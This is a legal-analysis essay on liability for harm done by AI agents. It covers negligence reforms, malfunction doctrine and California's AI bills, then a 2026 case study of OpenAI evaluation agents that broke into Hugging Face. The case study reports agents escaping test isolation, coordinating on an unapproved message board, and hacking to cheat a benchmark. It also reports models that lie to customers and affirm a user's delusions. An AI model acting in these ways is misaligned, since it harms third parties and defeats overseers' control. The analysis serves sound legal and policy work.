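Under present negligence law, a victim can trace her loss to a plainly careless developer and still lose her case. Ramakrishnan wants to keep negligence as the main basis of liability, but he finds that it gives no remedy for some serious harms and that proving carelessness can be expensive enough to deter victims from suing. Under his solutions, victims would still sue the company, and courts would consider the model's behaviour when deciding whether the company must pay. Other scholars and California's legislature have also sought standards for developers that demand less than a guarantee.

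### Harms that negligence law leaves out

Suppose a business tells its AI sales agent to keep the online shop profitable. The agent assures a customer that a worn-out machine has just been overhauled, and she pays $30,000 for it. The developer never tested whether its agent lies to customers. Under established American doctrine, the developer is not liable, because negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage. A duty to avoid causing purely financial loss exists only in narrow circumstances, such as a special relationship between the parties. Ramakrishnan, who uses a similar example, calls this gap a "remedial black hole" and thinks it obvious that such a developer should be liable.

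The classic case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which accountants carelessly audited a company and a lender lost money by relying on their report. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make the accountants pay because they had no special relationship with the lender. The developer of the sales agent is in the same legal position as those accountants. Ramakrishnan also imagines a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot gives share tips. Nobody could sue the trader for losses from the tips, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the parrot from the sales agent.

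Liability law protects other interests just as poorly. If a shop's AI security agent locks an innocent customer in, courts generally award damages for false imprisonment only if somebody intended the confinement. A child severely distressed by a chatbot's sexual messages would usually have no negligence claim against the developer.

One of Ramakrishnan's examples resembles the supplier's case. A model repeatedly enters an online database without damaging it, and the owner spends a lot of money finding out what happened and improving security but has no remedy in tort law. Ramakrishnan thinks the model's conduct could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, if the law treated the model as capable of violating it.

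### A duty modelled on crimes and intentional torts

Ramakrishnan thinks courts would go far too broad if they closed the gap by requiring developers to take care not to cause any financial or emotional harm. Some users grieved as if a friend had died when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so a general duty to avoid causing distress might make a developer liable for retiring any popular model. Similarly, a programming teacher whose student later cheats people online might be liable under a general duty not to enable fraud.

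He therefore proposes a narrower duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable person did them. The customer would have to show that the sales agent's statement met the legal definition of fraud, including that it was reasonable for her to rely on it. She would also have to show that the developer had been careless. A developer that had tested its agent thoroughly for dishonesty would owe her nothing, even though the agent lied.

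The best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee had defrauded a third party, and New York's highest court let the victim's claim for negligent supervision proceed, although the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer bears even more responsibility than the bank, because it made its agent rather than hiring it. The comparison is most convincing when the developer's own tests have shown the agent lying. Without such a warning, the developer looks more like an employer with no reason to distrust its staff.

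Ramakrishnan also notes that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour. He admits that basing a duty on those promises would stretch the usual rule, because the customer probably never relied on them.

In the supplier's case, the court would take the content of the duty from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The developer would have to take reasonable care not to release an agent that enters other people's systems without permission. The developer could make a good counterargument from the same Act, which lets some victims of hacking sue but expressly excludes claims under the Act for the negligent design of software. A court could still create a separate duty, but the developer could argue that Congress had considered this kind of liability and rejected it. Ramakrishnan leaves open which of these duties courts should recognise.

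### Letting the behaviour prove the carelessness

Under the new duty, the supplier would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan thinks victims of very bad behaviour can usually find the evidence, but that searching for it makes lawsuits expensive and uncertain, which lowers their settlements. Expert witnesses are also hard to find. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and their organisations depend on the developers for access to models.

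He proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a plaintiff can reach a jury by showing only that the model's behaviour was plainly faulty. Many American states already have such a rule for defective products. Negligence law has an older one, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for the kinds of accident that usually happen because somebody was careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something seriously harmful that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by others. The login and the fraudulent sale both fit the first definition. The second is useful when a chatbot agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her.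 Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against OpenAI have made similar allegations.

In its weaker form, the doctrine stops the judge from dismissing the supplier's case for lack of evidence that the developer was careless. The jury may infer carelessness from the login, but it doesn't have to, and the supplier still loses if the jury finds both sides' accounts equally likely. In the stronger form, the developer has to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care, so a jury that finds the accounts equally likely must find for the supplier. The same applies to the defrauded customer. In either form, the victim must still prove that the model's act caused the loss, and can recover for a financial loss only if the court also recognises the new duty.

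Whether the inference is fair depends on how much difference care makes. Suppose one developer in five is careless, and careless developers' agents misuse 5 in every 1,000 stray passwords they find, while careful developers' agents misuse 1 in 1,000. If all the agents find equally many passwords, there is a 56 percent chance that a given misuse came from a careless developer's agent. But if care only reduces the rate to 3 in 1,000, the chance falls to 29 percent, and most of the developers facing a jury will have been careful. In that case, the stronger form comes close to strict liability for any developer that kept poor records of its precautions. The stronger form is easier to justify for failures that developers already know how to reduce substantially.

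Courts could instead treat models as products and apply product law's existing malfunction rule. Ramakrishnan is open to this but points out that product law covers only goods sold or distributed commercially, so it would not cover, for example, a model that escapes from its developer's own tests. He also worries that product law focuses too much on customers. A federal appeals court rejected a bombing victim's claim against the manufacturer of the fertiliser used in the bomb, partly because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a court might ask what the company that licensed the agent expected and ignore the supplier.

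### Vicarious liability and the reasonable AI

Some scholars would make developers or users vicariously liable for what their models do, as employers are for their employees' wrongs. The victim would have to show that the agent did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and did it as part of its task. The company would then be liable even if it had been careful. Vicarious liability would therefore give a remedy to many victims who would otherwise have none. If a shop's sales agent lies to sell the shop's goods, the fraud is part of its task. But if an agent buying party supplies cheats a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the fraud probably falls outside its task and the victim gets nothing.

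Vicarious liability also reaches fewer companies. A testing firm may have missed the agent's tendency to lie, or a supplier of training data may have caused it, but neither is the agent's employer in any ordinary sense. Ramakrishnan would let victims sue such firms for negligence, or perhaps only for gross negligence. A developer that publishes a model's weights also doesn't employ every copy that strangers download.

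Deliberate wrongs are easier to judge, because a court can infer an AI agent's purpose from its behaviour without deciding whether it has a mind. Judging careless wrongs requires a standard for what a reasonable AI would have done. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) concludes that the reasonableness standard can generally apply to self-learning algorithms, and proposes a version that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

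Language models may be able to help define the standard. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study that compared people's and models' judgments of when omitting a precaution is negligent. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. But a model may judge carelessness as a juror would and still act carelessly. Most of the models that broke rules in Li and colleagues' experiments condemned their own violations when shown them afterwards.

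Ramakrishnan's main objection is that some models produce an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, without reasoning a court could examine, so it may make no sense to ask whether the model weighed the risks properly. He adds that vicarious liability for a model's carelessness can encourage the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer has two ways to keep criminals from getting help with hacking. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can check customers' identities and give approved ones a model that refuses less. The identity checks may prevent more crime, but the model given to approved customers looks careless if it ignores suspicious signs, so the developer has a reason to choose the training.

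### Comparing injury rates

A court can count injuries instead of examining the model's reasoning. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes comparing an algorithm's injury rate with the combined average for people and AI systems. He thinks a purely human standard would be too low, because AI should outperform people at many tasks, and that many fields have too few algorithms for a standard based on AI alone.

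Suppose people make 20 harmful unauthorised logins in every million price searches and AI agents make 5. If agents do 10 percent of the searches, the combined average is 18.5 per million, so a new model that makes 12 per million meets the standard. Once agents do 80 percent of the searches, the average falls to 8 and the same model fails. When agents are safer than people, the standard becomes stricter as the agents' share of activity grows, as Diamantis intends.

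Diamantis also says that the standard encourages companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. That is true only if a new model takes over work from people and older agents in proportion to how much each does. In the example, once the average is 8, a model with a rate of 12 still prevents harm if it does searches that people would otherwise have done, but the standard would treat it as negligent.

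The supplier would have trouble getting the figures, because the developer has most of the data on its agent and nobody counts the employees who misuse passwords. Chance also matters when harm is rare. If the average is 8 harmful logins per million searches, one would expect 4 in 500,000 searches. A model as safe as the average would still cause 7 or more about 11 percent of the time, so 7 would be weak evidence that a model is less safe than average.

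The comparison works best for an activity like driving, where authorities count accidents and everyone does roughly the same thing. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a general-purpose AI assistant that runs a house and burns it down through a malfunction. No group of people does the same job, and he sees no principled way to choose which other AI systems to compare the assistant with. He also objects that if nearly all competent doctors use a diagnostic model, comparing the model with those doctors would largely mean comparing it with itself.

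### Judging the model and its developer together

Under the two-part standard that O'Keefe and colleagues report, a developer owes less care the more reasonably its model behaved. The agent in the supplier's case behaved badly, so its developer would have to show great care. If the agent had instead made an understandable mistake, such as using a password that the supplier had cancelled an hour earlier, the developer could escape liability by showing much less care.

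The sliding scale fails when the developer caused the model's mistake. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks whether a mushroom is edible. The model looks it up in a database the developer has attached and repeats the wrong answer it finds there, and the user is poisoned. The model behaved reasonably, since it had no cause to distrust the database. The developer may have been careless in choosing the database, yet the proposal would require less care from the developer because the model behaved so well.

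Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue against vicarious liability, but it is at least as strong an argument against the two-part standard. A legislature could apply the lower standard only to mistakes in the model's own judgment. Courts would then have to establish where each mistake came from, which they could not do if nobody could explain the model's answer.

### Safe harbours and presumed negligence

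A legislature could instead list specific precautions and make the burden of proof depend on them. Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, proposes three for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can foresee or explain:

1. Somebody must monitor the system for unusual behaviour and warn potential victims.
2. The system must have an emergency brake that shuts it down.
3. Somebody must keep supporting the system after release and correct faults that the monitoring reveals.

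If a company omits a precaution it was responsible for, the court presumes it was negligent. If it took all such precautions, it is in a "quasi-safe-harbour", where the stricter rules of product liability do not apply and the victim must prove negligence in the ordinary way. Monitoring records may make negligence easier to prove. Depending on the circumstances, the responsible party could be the developer, the company running the system or even the user.

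Under this rule, in the login case, a monitor would detect the agent entering a site it had never used, with a password the company had not registered. Whoever runs the monitor would stop the agent and warn the supplier, and the developer would correct the fault. If there were no monitor, the supplier could rely on the presumption. The court would only have to check whether the precautions were in place, so nobody would need to know why the agent used the password.

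It is hard to decide what counts as taking these precautions. A weekly monitoring report would come too late to stop a login that takes seconds. Rachum-Twaig also notes that monitoring can invade people's privacy and that shutting a system down carelessly can itself be negligent, for instance if the agent is halfway through paying a company's staff. Correcting faults is uncertain too, because the cause of one system's failure may not affect another that has learned from different data. The presumption concerns only carelessness, so a supplier with a purely financial loss would still need a rule that allows compensation for it.

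### Audits as evidence

Certification goes further if it gives developers a defence. According to the law firm Pillsbury, California's SB 813 originally offered AI developers a "certification shield". Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI systems, giving their developers a defence against certain civil claims. If the shield had covered the supplier's claim, the developer could have defeated it by producing the certificate, even though its agent had logged in. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have had a commission draw up a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard".

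California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out by January 2028 how AI auditors can become "independent verification organizations" and how they can lose that status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers do not have to hire such an auditor, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state register of AI auditors.

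In the supplier's lawsuit, the developer could therefore show the jury its audit, and the supplier could argue that the auditor never checked what the agent does with stray passwords. The supplier might well be right, because the statute defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The developer may also pay for the audit. The fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

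Letting the jury decide how much weight to give the audit is better than the original shield, because nobody yet knows which audits predict safe behaviour. It also fits well with the malfunction doctrine. The login would be enough evidence for the supplier's case to reach the jury, and the developer could use the audit as part of its defence.

The table compares what each standard requires once the victim has proved causation and a kind of loss that the law compensates.

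| Standard | What the victim must show | What the developer must show | If nobody can explain the model's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty modelled on crimes and torts | The act would be a crime or intentional tort; the developer was careless | Nothing, but it can offer evidence of care | Carelessness may be hard to prove |
| Malfunction doctrine, weaker form | The model plainly malfunctioned | Nothing, but the jury may infer carelessness | The case still reaches the jury |
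| Malfunction doctrine, stronger form | The model plainly malfunctioned | That it took reasonable care | The developer loses if the jury is undecided |
| Vicarious liability | The model committed a wrong as part of its task | That there was no such wrong; its own care is no defence | Works for apparently deliberate acts, badly for mistakes |
| Injury rate | The model's rate is above the combined average | Nothing, but it can dispute the figures | Works if reliable figures exist |
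| Two-part standard | The developer took too little care, given how the model behaved | Nothing, but it can offer evidence of care | The court may not know whose mistake it was |
| Safe harbours | A precaution was missing, or the developer was otherwise careless | That it took the listed precautions | Works, because a court can check the precautions |
| SB 813 | Whatever the underlying claim requires | Nothing, but it can offer an audit as evidence | The audit may cover only the developer's procedures |

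### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California had earlier debated how much to demand of developers before any harm occurs. Its SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered the most expensive models and "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. An early version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. In August 2024 the legislature changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care". Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?* reproduces a passage from the legal publication Lawfare, which quotes the later wording and welcomes it as a step towards examining the people who build AI systems.

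Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care" would have required a guarantee. Financial auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. "Reasonable care", as Lawfare explains, usually means what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant met that standard.

The difference matters when the best available tests are not good enough. Suppose a developer's model has passed every known test for whether it would attack a power grid, but the developer knows that the model can often detect when it is being tested. The "assurance" wording would require good grounds for confidence in the model, which the developer might lack because of its doubts about the tests. If so, it could not lawfully release the model, however hard it had worked. Under the "care" wording, the developer could argue that it had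 done everything a prudent company would do. It would lose that argument only if a prudent company would have withheld the model because of the remaining doubt.

"Reasonable assurance" is closer to a guarantee, and harder to meet when nobody understands why a model acts as it does. The change made the bill less demanding for developers whose models are poorly understood, although the public most needs reassurance about those models.

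### Why rules before the event are still needed

Ramakrishnan wants rules that apply before harm occurs, even if courts adopt both of his reforms. The malfunction doctrine helps only victims who can prove what the model did, and the developer often holds the records. Neither reform removes the incentive not to investigate harm or enables a company to pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

One of the heavier penalties Ramakrishnan suggests would apply to a developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a safety precaution that a comparable competitor used. This would encourage companies to copy one another's safeguards, but not to try new ones. He doubts that any change to liability can fully correct developers' incentives, so he also wants independent checks before any harm occurs.

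He has changed his mind about this. In a 2024 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026 he writes that such capabilities are now emerging, while the understanding of how to make AI safe is still at an early stage.

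## Who answered for the AI agent intrusions of 2026

In the supplier example, a company had licensed an agent and an employee had given it a task. In 2026, four developers disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. No human had asked for a break-in, and no customer was involved. Each developer was running the model itself, so it was also the deployer.

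### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's case is the most serious. In July 2026 it was testing how well its models could hack, including a research model used only internally. According to the lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that stop its commercial models from attempting dangerous hacking. On 10 and 11 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using leaked credentials. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one part of its system to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

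METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack to get a better result on the test, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face concludes that the agents guessed it might host the test's reference solutions and broke in to cheat.

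Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a reprint of an alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr, Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error. The models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they did not. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Meta gave a similar explanation for a model that hacked another company during testing, and Google then made a disclosure of its own. Common Dreams'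 *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

OpenAI's agents also had targets other than Hugging Face. One agent got into what *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) calls Australia's Medicare statistics reporting service. Bot Mutiny dates that access to June, while *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) dates it to around September, perhaps because the public learnt of it then. Dickinson Wright also lists reported attempts on the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties".

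### Why American hacking law fits badly

The best-known offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law of 1986, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that the statute assumes a human intended the break-in, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended one.

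A prosecutor might try to convict the companies by attributing the agents' intent to them, as courts do with an employee's intent. The agents left a good deal of evidence of intent, including reasoning found by METR in which some of them described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thinks that attribution would be hard to make.

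A recent court ruling makes it harder still. In March 2026 a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help people shop on Amazon (discussed in Wu, 2026). In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the legal scholar Kerr (2026) describes the basic issue as whether an AI company commits a hacking crime when the user wants the agent on the site and Amazon does not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the appeal in June. In early August the same court ruled that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the Act. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) adds that the challenge is working out which person. With a shopping agent there are at least two candidates, the user who sent it and the company that runs it, but nobody had sent the agents to Hugging Face.

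Schneier asks why nobody has brought charges, and compares the attack with the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and accidentally crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. Losing control of a program is therefore no excuse. But Morris did intend his program to enter other people's machines, and that intent is missing in OpenAI's case.

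Ballard Spahr's lawyers think a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could still be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which has a recklessness standard. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally under that provision, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that followed. The victim's right to sue under section 1030(g) is limited in the same way, because it depends on a violation of the Act.

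The best evidence of knowledge concerns the days before the attack. OpenAI first said the agents escaped on 9 July. The lawsuit, which draws on OpenAI's August technical report, alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. If that is right, somebody at OpenAI knew before the attack that the agents could get out. But knowing of a risk usually counts as recklessness, not knowledge. To prove knowledge, a prosecutor would have to show that someone was practically certain the agents would enter another company's systems, and a company that has just repaired a system can say it expected the repair to hold.

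British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm to computers should be an offence.

### What officials and the companies said

Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". On that view, none of the four companies would face an investigation. A presidential order of June 2026 similarly directs the Justice Department to give priority to bad actors who use AI agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche went a little further and promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

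Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the department could use existing statutes against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that it may have to decide whether to make an example of one. Mills reports no criminal charges as of 13 October.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI companies were asking for. This is compatible with Patel's position, which was about how to use the FBI's resources, because a company that never faces prosecution can still owe its victims money.

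Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, expects the law to focus on companies' conduct. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said on a panel (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Other panelists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. Both points can be right, because carelessness is the usual basis for compensation but is rarely enough for a prison sentence.

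The companies described the intrusions as accidents of testing. OpenAI called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, disputes "unexpected". Researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere had published a paper about the same hacking test, ExploitGym, on 11 May. GPT-5.5 had captured 210 "flags", tokens that prove a successful break-in, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 using a weakness other than the one assigned. This was a clear sign that agents would leave the prescribed route, but a weaker sign that they would attack a company outside the test.

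### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim but did not sue. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the full records of what the agents did. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that nothing forced OpenAI to provide either. The chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September.

On 29 September a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes [it] to be accessed". The quoted phrase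 fits a case against a developer better than the federal wording does, because OpenAI plainly ran the agents that got in.

LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but barring that defence does not prove knowledge. The need to prove it is presumably why the complaint dwells on the weeks before the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were out of control.

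LASST has two further difficulties. The first is that nobody hacked it, so it sues under California's unfair competition law and says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. This argument is reasonable, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue under that law if it spent staff time responding to the practice it complains of. The second difficulty, the remedy, may be harder. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents, and asks for no damages. Such an order comes close to telling OpenAI to obey the law, which American courts avoid doing, and because of the word "knowingly", another unforeseen intrusion might not breach it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

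State and federal authorities have acted too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)). On 28 September, it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, according to headlines collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). Mills reports an inquiry by California's attorney general.

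The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the commission could act if a company had misrepresented how safe its systems were. It would need to prove only that the company misled the public, not that anyone intended the hacking.

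### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October that would close the gap over intent. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House.

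One clause would apply provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators (roughly, the deployers) that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. If an operator need only know that it is running an agent, nearly every business that uses one would meet the knowledge requirement. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a stricter test, under which the operator must know that its agent would cause damage recklessly. OpenAI might well avoid liability under that test.

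It is also unclear who has to be reckless. In American criminal law, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the agent must be reckless, a court would have to judge its state of mind from its behaviour, and the Hugging Face agents' own description of their conduct as unethical would be powerful evidence. Hawley seems to mean that the user must be reckless, since he says in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

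The clause on developers is closer to negligence. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and it failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. A developer that avoided such tests would gain little, because "reason to know" would cover a danger that its competitors had found in similar models. The parties in court would therefore argue mainly about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

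Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time", which amounts to a duty of care enforced by prison sentences. American law treats some carelessness as a crime, as in negligent homicide, but it usually requires a gross departure from reasonable conduct. A jury could find that a manager should have ordered one more test without thinking she belongs in prison. The clause would be easier to defend if ordinary carelessness led only to civil liability and prosecutors had to prove recklessness.

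The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This may be the most useful provision for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim did not want to sue. An attorney general could ask for an order stopping the evaluations without having to show a loss of their own.

Under the bill, the supplier in the earlier example could claim against the company as operator and, if the safeguards were poor, against the developer. But "loss" in the 1986 Act mainly covers the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, and losses from interrupted service. If the bill keeps that definition, the supplier could recover its consultants' fees but not the commercial value of its price list.

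Another proposal would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. A House Democrat released it as a draft bill on 7 October, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026), and it is probably Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Such a bill would help only victims who want to sue. It would help Hugging Face only if it allowed compensation for purely financial loss, because making carelessness easier to prove doesn't help a victim whose kind of loss the law doesn't compensate.

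On 8 September, Florida's attorney general proposed applying the state's law on aiding and abetting to developers and deployers of AI agents, according to Forkast. A person can ordinarily be guilty of aiding a crime only if somebody committed it, so the proposal would have to treat the agent as an offender. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend this step, but most legislators avoid it.

### The Hugging Face attack under five schemes

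Congress cannot now make the July attack a crime if it was not one already, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The attack is still a good test of how the main proposals would work in a similar case. The table assumes that OpenAI's and METR's accounts are accurate.

| Scheme | Who would answer | On what proof | Could it have prevented the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process duties | OpenAI, to a regulator | It skipped a required test, report or safeguard | Perhaps, if OpenAI had had to report the earlier escapes |
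| Negligence with a malfunction doctrine | OpenAI, to Hugging Face | The agents' act, causation and a loss the law compensates; OpenAI may have to prove its care | Perhaps, by discouraging the restart on 7 July |
| Strict liability | OpenAI, to Hugging Face | The agents' act, causation and loss | Perhaps, by making poor isolation expensive |
| Product liability | Probably nobody | A defect in a product that someone supplied | Hardly |
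| Law-following design mandate | OpenAI, to a regulator | The model did not reliably refuse illegal means | Yes, if the training worked and the mandate covered unreleased models |

#### Process duties

No federal law generally requires an AI company to disclose dangerous behaviour by its models, as CNA explains. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and states require notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule would necessarily cover agents that had escaped onto the internet but had not yet harmed anyone.

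California's SB 53 comes closer. The incidents it requires developers to report include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents' secret message board might qualify, but OpenAI could reply that cheating on a hacking test did not materially raise the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

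A stricter law could have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours that its agents had reached the internet. Going by the dates in the lawsuit, the state could then have known more than a month before the attack, if OpenAI itself had noticed. A regulator could have asked what had changed before the evaluations resumed. The report alone would not have stopped the attack, so preventing it would have depended on whether the regulator had the power and staff to intervene.

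The events of July are good evidence that disclosure helps other people. Anthropic looked for intrusions because OpenAI had reported one, and found three. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes two bills that Congress is considering. The Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. A shutdown switch would have been less useful in this case, because someone has to notice a problem before using it. The agents carried out the attack within days, and OpenAI did not publicly identify them as its own until eleven days after the attack began.

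#### Negligence with a malfunction doctrine

The lawyers quoted in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) consider negligence the most likely basis for a civil claim. Under the malfunction doctrine, Hugging Face would get its case to a jury by showing that OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, which would be a crime if people had knowingly done it. Hugging Face would not need to identify the specific mistake that led to the break-in. In the doctrine's stronger form, OpenAI would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

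OpenAI would have a serious defence. It left out the filters to measure how well the models could hack, which it could not do if they refused. Isolation therefore had to be the main precaution, and OpenAI did try to isolate the agents. Hugging Face's best reply would be that OpenAI restarted after agents had already got out once. Suppose another month's pause would have cost OpenAI $5 million, and an intrusion would cost its victims $100 million, the amount Hugging Face has demanded. The pause would have been worth its cost if it prevented an intrusion that was more than 5 percent likely. Given the earlier escape, a jury could easily believe the risk was higher than that.

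Later defendants will find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable, because each new intrusion is a warning to the whole industry. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) also notes that AI company leaders have said that the most sophisticated safeguards may fail.

The claim could still fail because of the kind of loss. If Hugging Face spent money on investigators and security but lost no property, it would probably recover nothing under existing negligence law. Its claim would then depend on the new duty Ramakrishnan proposes, which is modelled on crimes and intentional torts.

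#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, neither the restart nor the warnings would matter. Hugging Face would have to prove that the agents were OpenAI's and that they caused the loss. OpenAI developed and ran the models, so it would have nobody to share liability with and would be in the blaster's position. A court would still have to extend strict liability beyond physical harm.

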